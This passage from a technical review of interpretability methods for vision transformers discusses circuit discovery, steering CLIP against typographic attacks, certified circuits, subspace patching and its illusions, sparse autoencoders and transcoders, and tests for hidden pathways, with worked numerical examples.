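| EAP-IG | 0.063 | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Uniform Gradient Sampling | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.102 |

EAP comes close to exact patching here and is far better than chance. EAP-IG outperforms the exact measurements it approximates, so errors in the gradient cannot be the main weakness of these circuits. A more likely weakness is scoring each edge separately, which ignores how edges combine. This would also help explain Vi-CD's advantage, since Vi-CD measures each edge after removing others. It does not explain why EAP did so badly in Vi-CD's own comparison, but the studies used different replacement values, images and measures of success, and any of these could be responsible.

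### Accuracy on a single class

Vi-CD's comparison measures accuracy only on images of the target class. A supposed zebra circuit that labelled every large animal a zebra would therefore get a perfect score. High accuracy shows that the circuit is enough to produce the right answer for zebras in this setting, but not that it distinguishes zebras from anything else.

Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the edges of two class circuits and testing the result on images of both classes, without further training. They report that the merged circuits can tell the two classes apart, which a circuit that always gave the same answer could not do. A stricter test would run the zebra circuit alone on photographs of horses and check whether it gives the same answers as the full model, including its mistakes.

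### Steering along a typographic circuit

Żukowska and colleagues also extracted circuits for typographic attacks on CLIP, using the pairs with and without added text described earlier. They then tried to block the attack at the components these circuits had identified. For each component and token, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations with and without text, which gave a direction v. When the network processes a new image, the program changes the activation h to

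h − α · max(0, c) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

c measures how far h points along the text direction v, and α sets how much of that component to subtract. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), c is 3, so α = 1 gives (0, 4) and α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 4). If h points away from the text direction, it stays unchanged.

The results, in percent, average over attack words:

| | Large text | Many small texts | Text along the border |
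|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1 → 2.8 | 39.4 → 1.6 | 39.5 → 3.1 |
| Accuracy, images with text | 34.7 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 |
| Accuracy, images without text | 57.0 → 55.8 | 57.1 → 55.7 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength at which attack success fell by 90%, so success had to end up near 4% or below. The experiment measures how much accuracy is lost on images without text. The loss is small for large text (1.2 points) and scattered text (1.4 points). For text along the border it is 7.2 points, and it varies with the word, from 1.8 points when "orange" was blocked to 10.8 when "mask" was.

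Steering also recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Large text lowered accuracy by 22.3 points, and steering recovered 15.3 of them. The model mostly stopped predicting the written word but often gave another wrong answer instead.

As a control, steering along random sets of edges the same size as the circuit reduced accuracy about as much as steering along the circuit, but lowered attack success far less. Steering only along edges outside the circuit did not lower attack success until it had seriously damaged the model, and strong steering up to the middle layers made attacks more successful. The circuits therefore identify connections that matter for the attack.

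This is better evidence for the components than for the connections between them. The steering formula changes a sender's output, which may go to every later block, not just to the receivers in the circuit. Comparing the circuit with other edges from the same senders would test the connections.

Żukowska and colleagues could steer the model even when they included only edges into early layers, but Hufe and colleagues could read the word from CLIP's class token only in the second half of the network. The findings are compatible because Vi-CD's edges include the patch tokens, where the network can process the letters before information about them reaches the class token.

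A second application has a weaker control result. RoCOCO is a benchmark in which a model has to find the caption that matches an image, while some of the false captions contain added words about weapons or other dangers. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for three weapon classes and steered CLIP's image encoder along them with α = 0.4:

| Circuit | Danger captions retrieved, no steering | With the circuit | With random edges |
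|---|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 11.68% | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 11.68% | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 11.68% | 4.86% | 8.79% |

On average, random edges achieve about 40% of the reduction, so only about 60% is specific to the circuits. The correct caption ranked first for slightly more images in both conditions, rising from 40.4% to between 42.0% and 43.5% with the circuits and to between 41.5% and 42.0% with random edges. Some of the benefit apparently comes from mild steering of almost any kind.

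### Repeating the search

Some of the edges found in a single search may depend on the particular images used. Żukowska and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 images each time. They compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same class had similarities of 0.6 to 0.8.

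Two circuits of 200 edges would therefore share 150 to 178 edges. Two random sets of that size from the same graph would share about 20, for a similarity of 0.05. The searches clearly find something reproducible, but up to a quarter of the edges in one circuit may be missing from the next.

They also report that 34.5% of all edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class. That figure is probably a share of the edges that appeared in at least one run, because a circuit with less than 10% of the graph could not contain 34.5% of it. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Similar classes, especially dog breeds, shared more of the stable edges.

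Żukowska and colleagues attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job, and suggest treating the search as producing a distribution of circuits. Sample size also seems to contribute, since their circuits became steadily more alike as the number of images rose from 8 to 128. One could test for redundancy by taking two circuits and corrupting the edges unique to each in the full model, separately and then together. If the circuits are alternatives, corrupting either set should do little harm, and corrupting both should do much more. There is also a theoretical problem of explaining why several different circuits can fit the same data.

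### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use repeated searches to certify a circuit's components. Their method works with any search algorithm. It deletes each image from the sample with probability p, runs the search on the remaining images, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the results show that its chance of selection exceeds a threshold τ. If neither selection nor rejection is that consistent, the method leaves the component out as undecided.

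With 99.9% confidence, the decisions on all other components then stay the same for any sample that differs from the original by at most r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The main image experiments use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6. This gives log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so r = 1, and the guarantee covers a change to one of the 50 images per class. A higher p covers more edits but leaves fewer images for each search. At p = 0.99, a sample of 50 would leave half an image per search on average, so large guarantees need large samples. With 1,000 images per class, Anani and colleagues reached r = 59, and their certified circuits kept their advantage over uncertified ones.

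The guarantee covers the outcome of the search, not whether that outcome is correct. If all 50 photographs show zebras on grass, the search can select a grass-responsive component every time, and that component can receive a certificate.

Most of the gains also come from networks other than vision transformers. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on their own classes with 34% of the channels, while uncertified circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. In ViT-B/16, the best certified and uncertified circuits differed in accuracy by at most about 2 points. Those circuits were selected from the 9,216 output channels of the MLP blocks and included no attention heads or edges. Anani and colleagues certified edges only in GPT-2 Small, where certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

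No one has reported certified edges for a vision transformer, and computing time may be an obstacle. Certification takes only 2.4 times as long as a single search when the program can score each image once and reuse the scores. But whether Vi-CD removes an edge depends on which edges it has already removed, so it would have to repeat its whole search for each of the 1,000 samples.

The ResNet results also show that accuracy on one class is weak evidence of faithfulness. The full model classified 78% of the ImageNet images correctly, 17 points less than the certified circuits. On ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them, the model got 7% right and the circuits 94%. A circuit that succeeds where the model almost always fails does not reproduce the model's behaviour. Anani and colleagues see the circuits' higher accuracy as evidence that certification removes misleading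 features. But each circuit contains channels selected for one class and is tested only on images of that class, so a general bias towards the class would also raise its accuracy.

### Circuits under distribution shift

Two studies from 2026 test whether circuits can be used to predict how well a model will do on images unlike its training data. Peng and colleagues worked entirely with vision transformers. They used one measure to rank models before deployment and another to detect falling accuracy afterward by comparing a model's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on new ones. They report that the measures' correlations with actual performance exceed those of existing indicators by an average of 13.4% and 34.1%.

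In some tests, ordinary accuracy on familiar images predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones nearly as well as the circuit measure, or better. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. For models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, accuracy on sketches had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy on photographs, compared with 0.89 for one version of the circuit measure. For models trained on cartoons and tested on sketches, accuracy on cartoons had the higher correlation, at 0.92 compared with 0.89 for the circuit measure.

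Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare circuits between styles of image available in training. They extract one circuit per class and style, then measure the similarity S of every pair of circuits from two styles. For c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score is

CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − 1/(c(c − 1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

The first term is the average similarity of circuits for the same class, and the second is the average for different classes. If a model's dog circuits have a similarity of 0.8 across two styles, its horse circuits have 0.7, and the two dog-horse pairs have 0.3 and 0.2, its score is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. A high score means the model uses similar circuits to recognise a dog in a painting and in a photograph, and different circuits to recognise a horse.

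Across 48 models tested on PACS, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on a style left out of training, compared with 0.73 for accuracy on the training styles. Only 12 of the models were vision transformers, and for these alone the correlation was 0.91. On DomainNet, which has 345 classes, the correlation was 0.74.

Banerjee and colleagues also varied the shift directly, using an image generator to turn paintings into photographs in small steps. The score fell steadily in all four architectures, including ViT-B/16, so it does track changes in the images. But the link between stable circuits and good generalisation remains a correlation, since a model that learns better features for any reason may end up with both.

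## Patching features and directions inside an activation

An edge in a circuit carries a component's entire output, which can encode several properties at once, as can a patch token. Suppose an experimenter replaces the token of a red square with the token of a blue circle from another image. This changes both the colour and the shape, along with the object's position inside its image patch and everything that attention has brought in from other tokens. If the model's answer changes, any of these differences could be responsible.

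Using a blue square instead limits the contrast to colour, but it still does not show whether the network stores colour in a part of the token that could change without affecting the shape. Looking at single numbers in the vector rarely helps, because networks tend to spread a property over many numbers and use each number for several properties. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite evidence from language models that features correspond better to subspaces, each made up of one or more directions in the vector.

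To patch a single direction v of length 1, one moves the base image's activation h_B along v until it matches the source image's activation h_A in that direction:

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

With base activation h_B = (3, 1), source activation h_A = (1, 5) and direction v = (0.6, 0.8), the components along v are 2.6 for the base and 4.6 for the source. The patch therefore adds 2v to h_B, which gives (4.2, 2.6). The result has the source's component along v and keeps the base's component perpendicular to v.

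### Searching for the right subspace

An interchange intervention uses such swaps to test a hypothesis about how a network reaches its answer. The experimenter writes the hypothesis as a small high-level model with named variables. For example, a model for judging whether two objects are the same could read each object's colour and shape, compare the colours, compare the shapes, and answer "same" only if both match. If the image contains a red square and a blue square, setting the first object's colour to blue in this model changes the answer from "different" to "same". The experimenter then swaps the corresponding part of the network's activation and checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way.

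Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to swap. It rotates the activation's axes and swaps the values along only some of the rotated axes. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, and in some versions also the choice of axes, to make the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The network's weights stay fixed.

Ordinary patching measures the effect of a swap chosen in advance, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a swap that has the desired effect. The success rate of DAS is therefore meaningful only if it is measured on image pairs not used in training and compared with controls that should fail.

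### Same or different

The founding study of this kind in vision transformers is *Beyond the Doors of Perception* by Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned several encoders on two tasks, using simple objects in 16 shapes and 16 colours. In the discrimination task, the model decides whether two objects match in both shape and colour. In relational match-to-sample (RMTS), the image contains two pairs of objects, and the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. For example, the answer is "same" for a pair of red crosses and a pair of blue stars.

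Each object fit within one patch in the models with 32-pixel patches and within four patches in the others. Lepori and colleagues varied the objects' exact positions and the colour of every pixel so that the models could not solve the task by comparing single pixels. They trained the models on 6,400 images per task. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the base-size models with 14- or 16-pixel patches, where guessing would give 50%. The models were not trained on the photorealistic images, which show 3D objects on a table.

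| Pretraining | Discrimination | Discrimination, photorealistic | RMTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 |
| ImageNet labels | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 |
| DINO | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 |
| Masked autoencoding | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 |
| None | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

Attention in the CLIP models suggested two stages. In the first six layers, an object's tokens attended mostly to each other, and this within-object attention peaked at layer 3 (counting from 0). Attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6 in the discrimination task. DINOv2 had a similar pattern, even on the photorealistic images where it did no better than chance, so a model can show these stages without generalising.

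Lepori and colleagues then used DAS to test whether the first stage stores colour and shape separately. For colour, they took a base image whose two objects differed only in colour, and a source image containing an object in the colour needed for a match. Replacing only the colour subspace of one base object with the source object's should change the answer from "different" to "same". The correct answer for the source image was also "different", so a swap that just copied the source's answer would fail. They also tested the reverse change, from "same" to "different".

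They trained a separate swap for each property and layer, using 2,000 image pairs. Where an object covered four image patches, they shuffled the four source tokens during training, which forced the swap to use colour or shape information that all four shared.

The swaps worked in the early layers of the CLIP and DINOv2 models, and less well in the other models. From layer 5 on, swaps in the CLIP discrimination model succeeded no more often than chance. In RMTS, their success rate stayed near 50% in deeper layers, possibly because they transferred the answer for the whole image, which gives the right result about half the time.

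Changes from "different" to "same" are stronger evidence than the reverse, because almost any damage to one of two matching objects could make them look different, but turning a mismatch into a match requires the right colour or shape. Lepori and colleagues also repeated the swaps with the wrong object from the source image. These swaps succeeded no more often than chance, so the information came from the chosen object and was not spread over all the objects in the source.

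The colour test can show that colour is separate only if the source and base objects also differ in shape. Otherwise, swapping the whole token would also give "same". Reporting how often whole-token swaps succeed on the same image pairs would show how much the learned subspace adds.

### Testing the comparison itself

Lepori and colleagues used the subspaces to give both objects colours that no training object had. If the network has a general way of comparing colours, two identical new vectors should produce "same" and two different ones "different". This worked best with sums of two observed colour vectors and less well with their averages. Vectors sampled number by number from the observed range worked only to a limited extent, and random vectors did not work. The comparison evidently does not rely on memorised objects, though it fails on arbitrary vectors.

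RMTS also requires an intermediate judgement of whether each pair is the same or different. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read this judgement from the pair's tokens, then added the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair. In layer 5 of the CLIP model, this reliably made the network treat the pair as different. Adding the direction that agreed with the pair's existing judgement had little effect. In deeper layers, the probe stayed accurate but adding the direction rarely worked, which is another case of information remaining readable in a token that no longer determines the answer. The intervention also worked in DINOv2, but much less well in the models pretrained with DINO, ImageNet labels or masked autoencoding.

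In a separate experiment, they built the proposed structure into models trained from scratch on 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour. One extra training objective separated colour from shape, and another encouraged attention first within objects and then between them. Either one alone raised discrimination accuracy from 76.5% to about 94%. On RMTS, neither alone raised accuracy above 55%, but both together raised it to 94.1% (91.4% in a second table in the paper). The structure therefore helps a network learn the task, although this does not show that CLIP's success depends on it.

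Tartaglini and Lepori have since turned to object binding, which is how a network represents that several parts belong to one object. Their paper on whether line continuity plays a role in binding is in the proceedings of CVF's 2026 workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?*

### How a swap can use a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed that a subspace swap can produce the predicted answer without changing the part of the activation that normally carries the property. Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and then computes

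output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output always equals x. The first number varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. The third carries the signal. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| Direction patched | Hidden numbers afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
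| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Because the two inputs differ by 4 in the first number, the patch moves the activation along v by 4/√2, which adds 2 to both the first and the second number. The dormant second number is now 2, and its weight of 2 raises the output by 4. The output now equals the source's output, although the third number has not changed. A search based only on outputs, such as DAS, could return either this direction or the third number.

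In GPT-2 Small, an MLP block's hidden layer has 3,072 numbers and its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on the output. The same is true of ViT-B, whose MLP blocks have the same widths.

Makelov and colleagues patched activations in GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names. Replacing the whole hidden activation of one MLP block strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching only a single direction that DAS found in that activation reduced the preference by 46.7%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching a direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% after they removed its disconnected part.

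A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation suggests a dormant pathway but doesn't prove there is one. Swapping the full residual stream at that token reduced the preference by 123.6%, less than swapping the single direction did, yet Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as faithful to the model's computation. The direction can have the larger effect because the rest of the activation can work against it. Removing the disconnected part of the direction is the more informative test.

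In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive explanations that researchers would want to accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

The small network shows why the definition is hard to make precise. The input enters along the mixed direction with strength 1/√2, and that direction affects the output with strength √2. The product is 1, so an equally valid description is that the mixed direction carries the entire signal and everything at right angles to it contributes nothing. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example depend on the choice of axes. They argue that in a real transformer, a change of axes that removed the illusion would have to combine separate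 components, such as an MLP's hidden layer and the residual stream. Successful swaps in the MLP blocks between two communicating components would also suggest that nearly every one of those blocks represents the property, which they find implausible.

Lepori and colleagues made their swaps in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider a swap less likely to work through a dormant pathway. Lepori and colleagues' wrong-object control does not rule this out, though, because such a swap could also depend on having the right object's colour.

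### Splitting an activation into sparse features

DAS requires the experimenter to name a property before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from many activations, with no property in mind, and describes each activation using only a few of them. In a common version, called TopK,

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the activation, z lists how active each feature is, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. W_enc, W_dec and b are learned, and x̂ is the reconstruction. People then label a feature by looking at the images and image patches where it is most active.

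The reconstruction x̂ is never exact, and the error ε = x − x̂ can contain information that the model uses. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) accepts autoencoders that leave up to 15% of an activation's squared length unexplained. At that limit, the error's length is √0.15, or about 39%, of the activation's length. Running the network on x̂ would therefore disturb it even before the experimenter removed any features.

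To ablate one feature without this problem, one subtracts only that feature's contribution:

x_ablated = x − (zᵢ − zᵢ′) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, zᵢ its activity and zᵢ′ the replacement value, such as zero or the median over a dataset. The error stays in place, so if it also holds some of the property, the ablation will underestimate how much the property matters.

A feature's label can also be wrong, because attention mixes information between tokens and the image patch where a feature is active may not be the one that activates it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, traced CLIP features back to the input and found that these patches often differ. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" describes it better. Inserting the patches their method chose into an image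 restored a feature's activity better than inserting the patches where the feature was most active.

### The residual replacement model

The residual replacement model makes sparse features the nodes of a circuit. The features come from autoencoders trained on each layer's residual stream in a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 with registers. Researchers labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Early features mostly respond to simple properties such as colours and lines, and later ones to objects and their parts. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits inside a single image patch.

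For one image, the method first picks the k features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then works backwards, picking the k features in each preceding layer that most strongly affect those already chosen. It estimates the effects with attribution patching, the gradient approximation described earlier.

The developers measured faithfulness on 1,500 ImageNet images by setting all features outside the circuit to their median values. They limited each result to between 0% and 100% and combined the results for eleven circuit sizes, from no features to all of them:

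| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features ranked by total effect on the class | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features ranked by effect on those already chosen | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Neurons instead of features, with corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The paper's diagrams show circuits small enough to read, with three features per layer, but we cannot tell from the combined faithfulness score of 94.1% how well circuits of that size reproduce the output.

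### Correcting noisy gradients

Correcting the gradients brought the largest gain in the last step, from 52.2% to 82.3% for CLIP. Gradients in vision transformers are often noisy, partly because attention and layer normalisation disrupt them. For example, a step that divides a number by its own size turns 4 into 1. A small change to the 4 leaves the result at 1, so the gradient is zero. Multiplying this gradient by the input gives a contribution of zero, although the input produced the whole result. Treating the divisor as a constant 4 makes the gradient 1/4 and the contribution 1.

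The developers blocked the gradient through the divisor in the autoencoders' normalisation step. For the transformer, they used LibraGrad, which removes or rescales the parts of the gradient calculation that cause errors. They used the corrected gradients only to choose which features enter the circuit. The faithfulness test replaces actual activations, so the improvement is evidence that the correction picks better features.

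It does not help everywhere. For circuits made of CLIP's neurons, the correction raised faithfulness only from 30.2% to 32.4%.

### Effects between features

A circuit can reproduce the output even if its features do not influence one another as the diagram suggests. The developers therefore added a causality score. They ablate the circuit's features in one layer and measure the average percentage by which the activations of its features in later layers fall. If two later features fall from 4 to 2 and from 10 to 9, the average reduction is (50% + 10%) / 2 = 30%.

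The corrected circuits scored 54.5% for ViT, 54.8% for DINOv2 and 53.8% for CLIP, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. These scores support the claim that the chosen features affect later ones. But because the test removes all of a layer's chosen features together, it cannot confirm any individual arrow in the diagram.

A method can also score well on causality but poorly on faithfulness, because features can strongly affect later features that matter little for the class. The developers reimplemented Cross-Layer Attribution, an older method for convolutional networks that selects components by their effects on other layers. Its causality scores were equal or slightly higher, at 57.2%, 54.8% and 55.1%, but its faithfulness scores were only 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%.

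A third score measures how much performance the full model loses when the circuit is removed. The corrected circuits scored at least 99.6%, but random features scored 78% to 90%, so this test separates good circuits from bad ones much less clearly.

### What averaging over tokens discards

The residual replacement model averages each feature over all tokens to keep the circuits readable. This also makes the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per image. But the circuit then cannot show where on the image a feature was active, or whether its information was in the class token or a patch token. For example, a feature with an activity of 1.97 at only one of 197 tokens has the same average, 0.01, as a feature with an activity of 0.01 at every token.

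In the circuit for an image of a Granny Smith apple, features for green appear first, followed by features for round shapes around layer 6 and a feature for the apple itself in layer 9. This is a plausible account of which properties the network combines, but attention heads and MLP blocks are missing from the diagram and affect it only through the gradients.

The circuits can still help identify useful interventions. Photographs of freight cars in ImageNet often contain graffiti, and the circuit for one such photograph included a graffiti feature. The developers picked one misleading feature in each of seven classes and ablated it. The model became better at telling images of the class from images that contained only the misleading cue. The average area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method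 that analyses every training image of a class reached an average area under the curve of 0.917.

### Concept circuits from transcoders

An autoencoder describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder approximates what a block does to it. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, DINO and a supervised ViT. At each layer, the transcoder turns the MLP block's input x into sparse features z, and it predicts the block's output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

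zˡ = φ(W_encˡ xˡ),  ŷˡ = Σ W_dec^(l′→l) z^(l′), summed over l′ ≤ l

The function φ sets weakly active features to zero. Because the weights are the same for every image, Chen and colleagues could read a "global" circuit from them. The raw connection between two features measures how well the vectors the first one writes match the vector the second responds to. This value can be large even for features that are rarely active together, so Chen and colleagues multiplied it by how often both are active. A raw connection of 5 between features that are active together in 1% of cases becomes 0.05, while a raw connection of 0.5 between features that are active together in 40% of cases becomes 0.2.

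To test these connections, they replaced the ten most important features for a class with their averages. The table gives accuracy over 50 ImageNet classes:

| Features removed | CLIP | DINO | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Ten random features | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Top ten by raw connection | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Top ten by joint activity | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Top ten by the product | 22% | 62% | 44% |

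The combined measure clearly identifies features the models need, although the effect in DINO is modest. The test removes features, so it does not check the connections between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global circuits do not fully capture causal relations and that transcoders represent attention only indirectly.

They also extract circuits for single images, again using attribution patching and combining all tokens. In CLIP, these circuits were on average 24.4% more faithful than circuits from sparse autoencoders of the same size and sparsity.

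One experiment on Waterbirds compared a CLIP classifier's circuits for images with water and land backgrounds, then ablated every feature that appeared in only one of the two. Accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds over land fell from 98% to 95%. Ablating random active features instead lowered accuracy on the waterbirds from 48% to 22% and raised accuracy on the landbirds from 98% to 100%.

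The random result shows that ablation can shift a classifier towards one answer. A shift towards "waterbird" would produce the pattern that Chen and colleagues found, even if the classifier still relied on the background. They report results only for land backgrounds. Results for landbirds over water would help distinguish such a shift from reduced reliance on the background, since a general shift towards "waterbird" would lower accuracy there.

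Chen and colleagues also search for shortcuts automatically by looking for features that have a strong connection to a class but are rarely active in images of that class. They found graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had identified. Some features found this way may reflect interference, because they also attribute strong raw connections between features that rarely occur together to interference.

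*Representation Is Not Reliance* more directly compares having a feature with depending on it. Visual concepts found in a model trained on data with a shortcut also appear, as distinct and localised patterns, in a model trained without the shortcut. Finding a shortcut feature inside a model therefore does not show that the model relies on it. Weakening the concepts in the model trained with the shortcut did change its predictions.

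## Why a real effect can mislead about the mechanism

A patching effect can be real and repeatable and still support the wrong account of how a network works. For example, swapping activations within a subspace can change the output through a dormant pathway. Patching whole tokens and circuits raises similar problems.

### States that no image produces

Replacing only some of the tokens at a layer mixes two runs, whereas replacing all of them reproduces the other run. If an experimenter restores one clean token in a run on a blurred photograph, that token and its neighbours each come from a real image, but there may be no single image that would produce them all.

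Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, argue that such mixtures are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations of one class fill a disc of radius r, and two of them lie on its edge, at (r, 0) and (0, r) from the centre. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. Nearly all other shapes have the same problem. Grant and colleagues also found that three common interventions in language models moved activations away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting an autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by DAS.

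This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference. It can mislead if the unusual activation switches on a dormant pathway, also called a hidden pathway. In one worked example, a small network adds up three hidden units and answers "class A" if the sum is positive. The experimenter takes two class B activations and adds the average difference between the classes to each:

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
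|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the model's answer to A. The first does so only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while the second works through a unit that the model also uses for class A.

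Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units a patch switches on, or projecting the patched activation onto the region spanned by natural class A activations. In the example, projection removes the first patch's effect, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. But it also removes the second patch's effect, although no silent unit was involved. Both patched activations project onto the midpoint between the two class A activations, where the sum is 0. Projection can therefore reject a legitimate effect, and checking the active units is more informative here.

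Grant and colleagues also propose a correction for learned swaps such as DAS. They add a training objective that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. If a swap should turn a red square into a blue one, the target is the average activation for real blue squares. In a synthetic test, this reduced the distance between the patched and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of swaps still succeeded. They warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that the patch avoids hidden pathways.

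### Testing for hidden pathways

An intervention's distance from natural activations is a poor warning sign that it worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Switching the pathways off after an intervention showed whether it had relied on them. When the models had to choose "he" or "she", successful interventions that used a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Two standard distance measures did worse than chance at telling the two kinds of success apart in all four models.

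A distance check is even less useful for token patching in a vision transformer. A token copied from another image is a natural activation, and only its combination with the other tokens is unusual, so checking the token alone detects nothing.

Liu and Chen propose looking at later layers instead. They rerun the patched network but limit each later MLP neuron to the range it covers in natural runs that give the same answer. With LD for the logit difference, their score is

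score = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_limited)) / typical natural |LD|

If a patched run has a logit difference of 4 and limiting the neurons to their normal range lowers it to 1, the drop is 3. When a typical natural logit difference is also 3, the score is 3/3 = 1, which means that activity outside the normal range contributed as much to the decision as a typical natural logit difference.

This test worked well when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It often failed when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In that case, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

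Liu and Chen found no successful patch of a whole activation that scored above 1 in the original models, which had no planted pathways. However, that threshold detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations of normal values. Token patching produces such combinations, so the result offers little reassurance for vision transformers, even apart from the difference in models.

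Searching for an intervention is riskier than copying an activation. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted out-of-range pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes in the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all to under 5%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the information, its remaining successes still came almost entirely from the planted pathways, despite the penalty.

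### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even a perfectly natural intervention may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this a problem of identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a term from statistics for whether data determine a model's parameters uniquely. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, then tested every possible circuit inside it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as a combination of logic gates.

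They then worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto groups of neurons.

These counterexamples prove that a perfect score does not guarantee a unique explanation, but they do not prove that every large network has thousands of explanations. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues could search, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training on up to four tasks at once reduced the number. They also trained a larger network to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

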